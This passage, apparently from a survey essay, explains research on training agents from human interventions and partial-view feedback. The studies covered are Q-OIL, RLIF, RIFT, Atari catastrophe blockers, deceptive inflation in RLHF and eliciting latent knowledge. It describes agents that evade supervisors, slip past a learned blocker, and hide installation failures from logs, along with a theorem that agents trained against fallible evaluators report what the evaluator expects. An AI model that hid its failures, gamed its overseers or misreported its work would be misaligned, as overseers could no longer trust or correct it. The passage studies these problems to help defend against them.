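where α and β are fixed probabilities. The rule fitted the recordings best with k at 9 and δ at −0.158, on a scale on which finishing the task earns 1. Since δ is negative, the fitted rule responds to lost ground and not to a mere standstill.

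They used recordings they had set aside to compare this rule with one that predicts a takeover whenever the robot's current action is poor, and with random guessing at the rate people actually intervened. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.4% | 8.4% |
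| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Progress is the better predictor, but more than four out of five of the takeovers it predicts don't happen. People took over at about 11 per cent of the steps at which the robot's action was poor, and at about 7 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, silence at a given step raised the probability that the action was acceptable only from roughly 67 to 68 per cent. This estimate ignores objections that came a few steps late, so silence over a longer stretch may have been more informative. Still, these recordings give very little support for treating every silent step as approval of that step's action.

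The corrections were often poor as well. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the number of steps needed to reach the goal after a given action with the number needed after the best action. The ratio averaged 1.91 for human demonstrations but 3.16 for actions during interventions. In 30 per cent of interventions, the human left the robot further from the goal. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

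Some of this may come from the person taking over in an awkward position, and some from the person and the robot doing the task differently. For example, a person may grip an object from the left when the robot has learned to grip it from the right. The reference values come from a policy with its own preferred way of doing the task, so they may be too low for a good human move that doesn't fit it.

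### Learning from late and clumsy corrections

If simulated humans behave unlike real ones, researchers may pick the wrong learning method. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, ranked the methods by final success rate, and then repeated the comparison with simulated humans. The ranking was the same when the simulated humans followed the progress rule and their corrections came from a half-trained policy. Simulated humans that reacted to single poor actions produced a ranking that placed HG-DAgger too high. The probability of a perfect match by chance is only 1 in 720, but the ranking rests on four people and two tasks, and two of the six methods were versions of the researchers' own.

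In another comparison, HG-DAgger performed about as well as the best methods when the simulated corrections were perfect, but fell behind as the corrections got worse. Simulations with perfect corrections will therefore overstate how well a learner that copies corrections performs with people.

The researchers' own method, Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about what to try. The robot earns a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for every step under human control. The bonus makes the robot explore what the human did, but the task reward ultimately determines whether those actions are reinforced. As interventions become rarer, the bonuses have less influence.

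A bonus for interventions might teach the robot to get stuck. In ordinary reinforcement learning, with a bonus of 0.025 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step takeover would add about 0.45 to the value of the failing situation just before it, while completing the task earns only 1. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates. One predicts future task rewards without the bonuses. The other, which guides the robot's choices, adds only the current step's bonus to that prediction. When the researchers used a single estimate instead, performance got worse as they raised the bonus.

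On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. They also tested their method on a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. After 17 human takeovers in training, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts. With the strongest competing method, it never succeeded, even after 36 takeovers.

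Fewer takeovers alone would not show that a robot had improved, because it could also be making errors that people miss. RLIF, one of the competing methods, penalises the robot for what it did just before an intervention and so rewards it for being left alone. Q-OIL gives no reward for the absence of an intervention, and the researchers measured task success separately from takeovers. When people miss an error, the robot loses a useful hint, but if the error makes the task fail, the failure still lowers its task reward.

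### Checking every action

The single-action version of Amin and colleagues' protocol requires a human to object whenever an action loses more than the tolerance, and then demonstrate optimal behaviour from that state. Korkmaz and Bıyık consider it unrealistic for a robot to check each action with the human. The Q-OIL recordings suggest that people don't check each action even when they watch the whole time.

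Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and finishing the task earns 1. An action that loses 0.1 is an error, but on its own it doesn't reduce the value enough to count as a stall under the fitted rule. Nine actions that lose 0.03 each are all within the tolerance, but together they count as a stall. Under the 2017 test, a human who then takes over has raised a false alarm. The demonstration also starts several steps after the trouble began and is often far from optimal, so the proof no longer guarantees that the true reward function remains after each cut.

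One could adapt the protocol to treat several consecutive steps as a single action. The human's objections would then match the test better, but the poor corrections would still be a problem.

People who watch for stalls will also miss errors that don't slow the robot down. The tasks in the Q-OIL study reward only completion, so a robot that does badly soon stops making progress. But the car that boxes in its neighbour is in the parking space after one step. A supervisor watching for stalls would be more likely to interrupt the car that leaves its neighbour room, because it is still manoeuvring on the road.

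## A simulated lander that avoids interventions without landing

A robot that is rewarded for avoiding human intervention can earn its reward without doing its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show this in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, using Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small craft has to come down gently on a landing area. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor presses an emergency stop only when the craft descends too fast near the ground. One learner gets a penalty for each stop and no other reward, and it learns to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground.

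This learner draws very few objections, but it does not land. Researchers had been training agents on human objections for almost a decade by then, and the earlier work helps explain this failure.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch for about four and a half hours as an agent learned to play a slowed-down Atari game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the human blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The agent also earned the game's usual points, so unlike the lander it had a reason to do more than avoid penalties.

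The researchers used the human's decisions to train an image classifier, the Blocker, which then took over supervision for another 12 to 24 hours. They set it to block in doubtful cases because they preferred false alarms to missed catastrophes. Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong and Space Invaders, and its death rate in Road Runner fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

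An earlier version of the Blocker had done much worse in Road Runner. Agents playing this game often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where they score more than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this, presumably because the scene looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

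Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting the human's labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. After retraining, the average death rate was 20 times lower. A few mistakes by the human had apparently caused the Blocker to miss some fatal actions, and the agent was rewarded for finding them because it gained points by dying.

In Space Invaders, the agent reacted to interventions much as the lander did. When the human blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had not been penalized. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the human had no chance to block it from shooting them. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples this way would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

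The researchers also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode, yet the agent never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because it forgot to avoid the bottom of the screen. Once it had learned to stay away, it no longer received the penalty, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Its probability of moving into the forbidden zone varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off learning and random choice, it stopped trying to enter the zone. A long period without objections can therefore be harmful even if the human misses nothing, because the agent may need an occasional objection to remember what the human dislikes.

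A good agent also makes the supervisor's work harder. The time a human needs to train a Blocker is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only one catastrophe in about 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days of continuous watching. Robotics researchers are still trying to relieve the human of this work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to intervene in a robot's actions, what to do instead and when to return control, with a human as backup.

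### Intervention as the only reward

The Atari experiments added the penalty to a reward that already described the task. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses no task reward. The robot receives −1 for the step just before a human intervenes and 0 for every other step, and learns to maximise the total.

This method is attractive because people often recognise trouble more easily than they can correct it. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to do the same, while a car that learns to avoid interventions has to drive so that nobody needs to brake. The robot can therefore become better than its supervisor, if the supervisor tends to intervene when the robot does badly.

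In simulation, Luo and colleagues modelled a supervisor who intervenes with probability 0.95 when their own action is clearly better than the robot's, according to a reference value function, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. In one test, a two-legged walker learned from a supervisor who could reach only about 20 per cent of the standard score. RLIF reached 103 per cent, while HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections, reached 12 per cent. RLIF's score fell to 19 per cent when interventions came at random moments, and to 34 per cent when the supervisor judged the robot by a poor value function.

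The method also worked with a human supervisor. A robot arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials after six rounds of training, and unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials after seven. The human intervened whenever the robot appeared to be doing badly. People often step in when progress stalls, and a person who did so would soon intervene if the peg hovered above its hole. The lander's supervisor intervened only when the lander descended too fast, so hovering did not trigger an intervention.

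### Why hovering is as good as landing

The lander's behaviour has a geometric explanation. As in the 2017 work, one can describe a policy by its occupancies, which here are the shares of time it spends taking each action in each state. With these shares as coordinates, each policy is a point, and all possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides and no dents.

In the parking example, states are enough to describe the policies. The shares for the three states (on the road, boxing in the neighbour and leaving room) are (0, 1, 0) under the quick policy and (0.19, 0, 0.81) under the careful one. A third policy, driving round for ever, gives (1, 0, 0). These three points are the corners of a triangle. The other points in the triangle belong to policies that mix the three or drive round for a while before parking.

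Suppose a supervisor objects whenever the car boxes in its neighbour. The intervention rate is then

0 × (share on the road) + 1 × (share boxing in) + 0 × (share leaving room)

This function is linear, so it increases steadily in one direction across the triangle, like height on a tilted board. It is lowest along the whole edge between careful parking and driving round for ever. On any shape of this kind, the lowest points of a linear function form a corner, an edge, a flat side or, if the function is constant, the whole shape. Mathematicians call each of these a face. The minimal-intervention face contains the policies with the fewest interventions.

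The size of this face depends on which actions the supervisor objects to. If the supervisor objects to every departure from the optimal action, and each state has only one optimal action, the face contains a single policy. In the parking example, that policy is the corner for careful parking. At the other extreme, if the supervisor objects to only one bad action, the face contains every policy that avoids it. For the lander, these policies include landing gently, hovering and flying away.

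Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by how much the true reward varies across the face:

spread = highest true value on the face − lowest true value on the face

The smaller the spread, the more informative the interventions. If the spread is zero, the policies on the face, which all minimise interventions, are equally good. In the parking example, careful parking has a true value of 0.81 and driving round for ever has a true value of 0, so the spread is 0.81. An overlooking judge, who never raises a false alarm, always leaves the optimal policy on the face, so the spread is the most a learner can lose by choosing the wrong policy there.

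RLIF has nothing to guide this choice. If at least one policy avoids all interventions, every policy on the face does so, and each receives a total reward of zero. In effect, the supervisor has removed some actions from the task, including those that would make a later intervention unavoidable, and none of the remaining actions earns any reward. The learner's behaviour then depends on incidental features of the training. For example, the algorithm used for the lander also favours varied actions. Pronovost and colleagues found that repeated runs of RLIF with the same supervisor produced quite different behaviour.

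No rule for choosing among the policies can solve this by itself. If a face contains several policies, then whichever one the rule picks, another would be better under some possible true reward function. As with the human behind the wall, the learner needs information from elsewhere.

### Staying close to a prior policy

A robot under human supervision has usually had some training already. RIFT, short for residual intervention fine-tuning, uses the policy it starts with as the missing source of information. The learner maximises the expected discounted sum of

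−(1 if the supervisor stops the robot, otherwise 0) − ω × KL(new policy, prior policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the prior policy in the same state, and is zero if they are identical. The number ω sets how much this distance counts. At ω = 0, the formula becomes RLIF's.

If the learner makes only one decision, the solution is simple:

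new probability of an action ∝ prior probability × exp(−probability of a stop / ω)

Suppose the prior policy parks quickly 50 per cent of the time, parks carefully 45 per cent of the time and drives round for ever the other 5 per cent. The supervisor always stops the car when it parks quickly. With a small ω, the learner almost never parks quickly, and it keeps the old nine-to-one ratio between parking carefully and driving round for ever. An RLIF learner with no preference between those two might choose each half the time.

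| Policy | Quick | Careful | Drives round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.61 |
| RLIF | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.41 |
| RIFT | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.73 |

Both learners get rid of the interventions, but RLIF ends up worse than the policy it started from. In a longer task, the learner must also account for where each action leads. As ω approaches zero, RIFT then behaves like a learner in the smaller task whose reward for each action is the logarithm of the action's prior probability, plus a bonus for varied actions. This log probability takes the place of the unknown task reward.

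Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT always leads to fewer interventions than the prior policy, unless the prior already has as few as possible. For a small change in the right direction, interventions fall in proportion to the change, while the penalty for leaving the prior grows only with the square of the change, so some change is always worthwhile. The proof does not show whether the robot gets better at its task.

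An emergency stop ends the run, but RIFT estimates the reward that would have followed if the run had continued. Without this estimate, the learner would treat each stop as losing all the later reward it could have collected. In a test where stops carried no penalty, this loss alone made the lander avoid them at the cost of landing.

### Results with less informative supervisors

In the main experiments, the simulated supervisor had access to the optimal policy and stopped the craft whenever an action's value was more than a threshold B below the best action's value. The researchers chose thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 based on RLIF's performance. The prior policies were trained to imitate an optimal pilot, with varying success. RIFT landed more often than RLIF throughout, and its advantage was greatest when B was high and the interventions were least informative. When the prior landed about half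 the time, RLIF needed highly informative interventions to succeed because it lost the abilities the prior already had.

A threshold on single actions can allow large losses to build up. With B at 5, a craft that loses 4 points per step never prompts a stop. At the discount factor used here, γ = 0.99, those losses add up to 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 points, while a score of 200 counts as a successful landing. Luo and colleagues' guarantee for RLIF has the same weakness, because it includes a term proportional to the supervisor's threshold divided by 1 − γ.

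The best value of ω rose as the stops became less informative, which makes sense because the learner then had to rely more on the prior. ω did not need careful tuning, since values within a factor of ten of the best one did almost as well.

Other tests used an unreliable supervisor. In one, the supervisor stopped the craft a fixed number of steps late, so the learner received the penalty for whatever the craft was doing by then. In others, the supervisor missed errors at random or raised false alarms. The table gives the share of successful landings.

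| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of errors at each step | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of errors at each step | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| False alarm in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

Without any of these faults, RLIF landed successfully in 62 to 66 per cent of attempts and RIFT in 99 per cent. RLIF's success rate often varies by 20 percentage points either way between training runs, so small differences between its figures mean little.

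The formula for a single decision shows how RIFT can tolerate so many missed errors. If the supervisor misses 99 per cent of cases of quick parking, the average penalty is still 0.01. With ω at 0.001, that multiplies the prior probability by e^(−10), reducing it from 50 per cent to about one in 22,000. If the supervisor misses every case, there is no penalty and the probability stays at 50 per cent. The simulated supervisor also had a new chance to notice the error at every step, whereas an inattentive person may miss many steps in a row.

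False alarms do more harm because each one cuts a run short, so the learner doesn't see what would have come later. Pronovost and colleagues say that RIFT remains significantly better than RLIF even at extreme rates of false alarms. Their figures support this when up to 98 per cent of runs have false alarms, but at 99 per cent the two methods are practically equal.

Consistent false alarms had a different effect. The researchers tested supervisors who stopped the craft at descent speeds that the expert pilot itself used. RLIF again stayed away from the ground. RIFT learned to approach the landing area more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back to try again after a failed attempt. It had therefore learned from the stops and was not just repeating the prior policy.

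### What a prior policy has to add

RIFT works only if the prior policy contains information that the interventions lack. To test this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior from scratch with the intervention penalty as its only reward. It landed about half the time, like the earlier imitation-trained prior. But RIFT now did hardly any better than RLIF, because the prior had learned only from the interventions. With a random prior, RIFT did worse than RLIF, and when the researchers raised ω to 100, it stayed close to the prior and didn't improve.

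All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated. Most compared the lander's actions with those of an optimal policy, and the rest applied fixed limits to its speed or position. The researchers acknowledge that their model of the supervisor leaves out reaction delays, although they ran tests with delays, and that no equation will match human behaviour exactly. They also note that if a supervisor tended to intervene just before the robot completed its task, learning to avoid interventions would make the robot worse at the task.

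The prior also has to be right where the supervisor isn't looking. When the supervisor objected only to the craft's horizontal movement, some of the RIFT landers crashed because the interventions didn't discourage hard landings and the prior did not reliably prevent them. Similarly, if a car's prior policy came from copying the human behind the wall, the car would box in the neighbour there. Nobody would stop it, and RIFT would keep it close to the copied behaviour.

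## Evaluators who see only part of what the agent did

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI, among them Paul Christiano, trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People judged videos of its attempts. As Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the evaluators sometimes believed that the hand was grasping the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. The lander that stayed off the ground, by contrast, drew neither objections nor praise.

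The hand learned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of behaviours, such as two clips of a robot or two answers to a question, and say which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores behaviours and tends to give the preferred one in each pair the higher score. They then train a policy to earn high scores from the reward model. If people see everything and choose according to the exponential formula for a noisy judge, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every possible run, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

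### Rating what one believes happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what this method learns when people see only part of a run. A run's return is the sum of its rewards. The human sees some observations from the run, such as a video or a log file, and assigns a probability to each run that could have produced them. The believed return is the average return of these possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. The human then chooses between runs by the same exponential formula, with believed returns in place of true ones.

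The standard learner is designed as if the human saw everything, so it assigns the believed return to what the agent actually did. With enough comparisons, and if a given run always produces the same observations, training favours the policy with the highest average believed return, or apparent value. This can differ from the policy's true value, which is its average actual return. Direct preference optimisation, a variant that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

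### An installation with a hidden failure

In an example from Lang and colleagues, a software assistant has installed graphics drivers and may go on to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. The human sees only a log file. The installation succeeds with probability p, and the assistant has three options:

- It can stop after the drivers, for a return of 1.
- It can install CUDA with normal logging, for a return of 11 if this succeeds and −4 if it fails.
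- It can install CUDA with error messages switched off, for a return of 11 if this succeeds and −4 − r if it fails. The number r measures how much the human dislikes concealment.

The log always records a success. But if an installation fails with error messages switched off, the log looks exactly as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. Suppose that a human who sees such a log suspects a hidden failure with probability q. The believed return is then

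q × (−4 − r) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q(5 + r)

After a hidden failure, the true return is −4 − r, so the human overestimates it by (1 − q)(5 + r). Failures happen with probability 1 − p, so an assistant that always switches off the error messages gains (1 − p)(1 − q)(5 + r) on average from this overestimate.

With p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and r = 1, the values are as follows:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
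|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors switched off | 3 | 4.5 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but training selects the policy that hides failures. Hiding a failure replaces a visible failure, worth −4, with an ambiguous log that the human rates at −2. Hiding looks better than normal logging whenever q is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83 per cent here. When Lang and colleagues trained a learner on the choices of a simulated human and varied q and r, it switched from hiding to normal logging exactly at the threshold this formula gives.

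The loss in this example is only 0.5, but it grows with r. Suppose the human detests concealment, so that r is 95, but suspects it only 4 per cent of the time. Hiding then appears to be worth 4, which is still above 3.5, but is actually worth −44. Hating being misled doesn't protect people who rarely suspect it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define a run's overestimation error as the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The underestimation error is the amount by which the believed return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't fall short. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these two errors over the runs of a policy π.

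Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and apparent value are both higher, regardless of intent. It shows overjustification if its E⁻ and true value are both lower. The assistant that hides failures shows deceptive inflation compared with normal logging, since its E⁺ is 1.5 instead of 0 and its apparent value is 4.5 instead of 3.5.

Overjustification means giving up too much to correct a bad impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor reporting on the past week. Fifteen minutes would be enough for the report and would leave time to discuss what to do next. The longer report leaves the supervisor better informed, but the student gets no advice.

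By their main theorem, this kind of training can go wrong in only these two ways. Let π* be a policy with the highest true value and π̂ one with the highest apparent value. If a given run always produces the same observations, and neither policy is best by both measures, then π̂ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with π*.

The proof is short. For every policy,

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = apparent value − true value

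Compared with π*, the policy π̂ has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the right-hand side is larger for π̂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

[E⁺(π̂) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π̂)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, π̂ shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, π̂ shows overjustification.

If the human never underrates the best policy, E⁻(π*) is zero and the second bracket can't be positive, so only deceptive inflation is possible. Such a human resembles the overlooking judge, who misses errors but never objects to good behaviour.

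Greater suspicion may only replace one failure with the other. Suppose the installation succeeds one time in ten, so that the assistant should stop after the drivers. With r still at 1, a human who is 90 per cent suspicious of the resulting log gives this policy an apparent value of −4.4, compared with −2.9 for installing with errors switched off and −2.5 for installing with normal logging. Training therefore selects installation with normal logging, even though it will probably fail, because even a visible failure looks better than a log that might conceal one. The true value falls from 1 to −2.5. When the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because switching off the errors always looks better than stopping: it produces either the same log or a visible success.

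In a second example, the problem is trust. The assistant may install NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and the normal log records only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as no installation. Compared with stopping, a success is worth 5 and a failure −1. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves its success, but the human dislikes reading it, which reduces the value of a success by 1. If success and failure are equally likely, a normal installation is worth 2 more than stopping, and one with a long log 1.5 more. If the human sees an empty log and believes with a probability above 30 per cent that NumPy is installed, training selects an assistant that never tries to install it. Below 30 per cent, training selects the long log. Training never selects the normal installation, although it is the best policy, because the human rates all empty logs the same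 and an assistant that doesn't try always produces one, while an assistant that tries sometimes fails visibly.

In these examples the human's belief stays the same whatever policy the agent follows. Lang and colleagues show that if the human knew the policy and the environment and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true values would be equal. Someone who knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA with error messages hidden would recognise every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but the result suggests that people who learn an agent's habits will judge it better than people who see each run in isolation.

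It isn't always possible to fix the ratings instead. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example that could describe a courier robot that can leave a parcel in the porch, put it behind the bins, or hand it to a neighbour. The human likes the neighbour best and the porch least, but sees only the porch, through a doorbell camera. The porch is empty whether the parcel is behind the bins or with the neighbour. Occasionally the neighbour is out, and the parcel ends up in the porch. If the human rates an empty porch above a parcel in the porch, the robot learns to use the bins, because that always leaves the porch empty. If the human rates it lower, the robot learns to use the porch. No consistent way of rating the camera images makes the neighbour the robot's first choice.

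In other examples from Lang and colleagues, training selects the best policy, which looks better than it is, or a poor policy, which looks worse than it is. A large gap between a policy's apparent and true value is therefore not in itself evidence of a large loss.

### Credit for an unnoticed error

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, an unnoticed error simply goes uncorrected. When people compare behaviours, they credit an unnoticed error as good behaviour, and the reward model changes to match their judgement.

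Take the car that can park carefully in plain view, for a value of 0.81, or behind a wall, where it boxes in a neighbour. The hidden space has a true value of 0.45, but it would be worth 0.9 if the neighbour could get out. Suppose the human notices the trapped neighbour one time in ten and otherwise assumes that all is well. If the human gives numerical ratings and the learner averages them, the hidden space gets

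0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.855

This is more than 0.81, so the car learns to park behind the wall. More ratings only make the average more precise. The 2017 algorithm would learn from the occasional objection and ignore the times when the human says nothing. Here nine favourable ratings outweigh each unfavourable one, and the car would learn to park carefully only if the human noticed more than one case in five.

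A reward model that can't distinguish the hidden space from an open one must give both the same score, so when the human objects to what the agent does in the open space, the hidden space's score falls too. A more detailed reward model fits the ratings better, so it reproduces the human's mistake more closely.

Training can reproduce such a mistake even if the observer is a program. Lang and Forré describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2024) in which a simulated overseer could see that the agent had reached a goal but not whether it was a good one (a diamond) or a bad one (a ghost). The agent learned to approach the ghost.

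### Taking the human's beliefs into account

A learner that knew what the human believed could attribute each rating to the behaviour the human thought they saw. If someone praises the robot hand because it appears to be gripping the ball, the learner should conclude that grasping is good and leave the score for hovering in front of the ball unchanged. Lang and colleagues tested this by giving a learner the exact beliefs of their simulated human, and r was 1 in all four tests.

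| Task, chance of success and belief | Standard learner | Learner that knows the beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%; suspects hidden failure 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10%; suspects hidden failure 90% | Normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50%; trusts silent log 90% | Stops | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy, 50%; trusts silent log 10% | Long log | Normal logging | Normal logging |

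Knowing the human's beliefs corrected the policy in three of the four cases. It may not correct it in the first, because the feedback fits more than one set of rewards. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. If the human thinks both are equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of the two returns, which is 11. Returns of 15 for a success with error messages off and 7 for a success with normal logging would fit just as well. With those returns, hiding errors has a value of 5 and normal logging 1.5, so a learner that settled on them would hide errors. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the human would make the same choices under either set of rewards.

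Lang and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Two return functions lead to the same comparisons exactly when their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the human's belief for every possible observation. They call the set of such differences the ambiguity, excluding any that no reward function could produce. Some ambiguity also remained in the second case in the table, and they attribute the learner's success there to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit all the feedback lead to worse policies than the standard method does.

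In the NumPy example, however, there is no ambiguity for the learner. The human is unsure only whether, once Python (which NumPy needs) is in place, a silent log means that the assistant stopped or that it installed NumPy successfully. An assistant that tries to install NumPy without Python fails visibly. By comparing this run with one where the assistant does nothing, the learner can find how much worse a failure is than no attempt. Adding this difference to the return for a visible failure with Python in place gives the return for stopping. The learner also knows how likely the human thinks it is that a silent log means success, so it can subtract the part of the rating that comes from stopping and work out the value of a successful installation from what remains.

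Without ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the beliefs leads only to slightly wrong returns. But somebody still has to specify the beliefs, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a complex environment.

They also mention mixing cheap ratings based on partial observations with expensive ones based on everything. The number of expensive ratings needed depends on how bad the hidden failures are. In the CUDA example, suppose the human fully inspects a random share of runs, and the learner averages numerical ratings as before. With q at 0.5 and r at 1, the human must inspect two-thirds of the runs before normal logging gets the higher average rating. With q at 0.04 and r at 95, just over one run in a hundred is enough, because each inspection that uncovers a failure lowers the average so much. Random checks are therefore most useful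 when the human rarely suspects a failure but failures are very severe, provided the checks reveal everything.

### Beliefs about a few features

Lang and Forré simplify the description of the human's beliefs by using features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature has a true strength in each run, and the human forms a belief about these strengths from what they observe. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by the human's reward for that feature. The human's rating is the same sum, but with the believed strengths. Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows both sets of strengths and all the ratings, and has to find the rewards.

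In the parking example, the human's reward is 0.5 for full shade and −0.8 for blocking a neighbour. Suppose the human sees two spaces in the open. One is fully shaded and blocks nobody, so its rating is 0.5. The other is half shaded and blocks a neighbour, so its rating is 0.25 − 0.8 = −0.55. The learner can calculate the reward for shade from the first rating, and the reward for blocking from the two together. A third space, behind the wall, is fully shaded and blocks a neighbour whom the human can't see, so the human rates it at 0.5. If the learner's model accounts for the wall, it treats this as a rating for shade alone and calculates the true return as 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

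This works because the human recognises blocking somewhere. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines every return if the true features of each possible run are a weighted sum of the feature strengths the human believes in after different observations. They call such a model of the human complete. The condition is also necessary if nothing else is known about the rewards. If the human never perceives blocking, all their beliefs have the form (shade, 0), and no weighted sum of these includes any blocking. The blind spot in the 2017 protocol then remains, however well the learner knows the human.

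Nobody has a list of the features people think in, so Lang and Forré also consider models that don't match the human exactly. Such a model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model of the human allows. It can represent all these combinations if a linear map takes its features to the human's and agrees with what the human believes about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to supply the features, because researchers have found linear maps from the internal activity of language models to concepts that people can interpret. They present this as a preliminary proposal and leave its empirical development to future work.

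### Asking the agent what it did

Researchers would have less need to model the human's beliefs if the agent could correct them. Lang and colleagues note that it would help if people could question the agent about the parts of a run they didn't see. But then the agent has to learn to answer honestly, and people have to judge its answers. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021, using "latent" for facts hidden from the person asking.

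*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to describe the problem. In these networks, arrows lead from causes to effects and from information to the decisions based on it. The agent observes some variables, is asked about another, and answers. An evaluator uses their own observations to make a best guess at the truth. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

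An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an "evaluation simulator" if it gives whatever answer the evaluator will think correct.

Suppose a separate reporting agent, which sees both the commands and the log, answers questions about the CUDA installation. The evaluator sees only the log. The installation failed with error messages suppressed, and the agent is asked what happened after the driver installation. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure, their best guess is that the assistant stopped. The reporting agent then receives a reward of 1 for answering "it stopped" and 0 for "it failed".

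Theorem 5.1 generalises this case. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its reward however its environment changes. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved earlier that such an agent needs an accurate model of the world, so it has the information that the installation failed. But its reward depends on matching the evaluator, so it answers that the assistant stopped.

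Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. Suppose the evaluator examines the computer after some hidden failures and recognises them, but the agent can't predict when. If this happens 60 per cent of the time, "it failed" gets an average reward of 0.6 and "it stopped" gets 0.4, so the agent does better by being honest. At 30 per cent, "it stopped" gets the higher reward. The agent's incentive depends on how often the evaluator is right in each kind of situation that the agent can distinguish. An evaluator who is right 95 per cent of the time overall, but always wrong about hidden failures, rewards honesty about everything except those failures.

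### What the impossibility theorems assume

The proof of Theorem 5.1 applies to almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects its reward only directly, not by changing something else the reward depends on. This excludes an assistant that edits the log the human will use to judge it, which is why the example needed a separate reporting agent. The proof also requires that no single policy is best under all conditions. Friedl and colleagues note that later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extends Richens and Everitt's theorem to agents whose decisions influence their environment.

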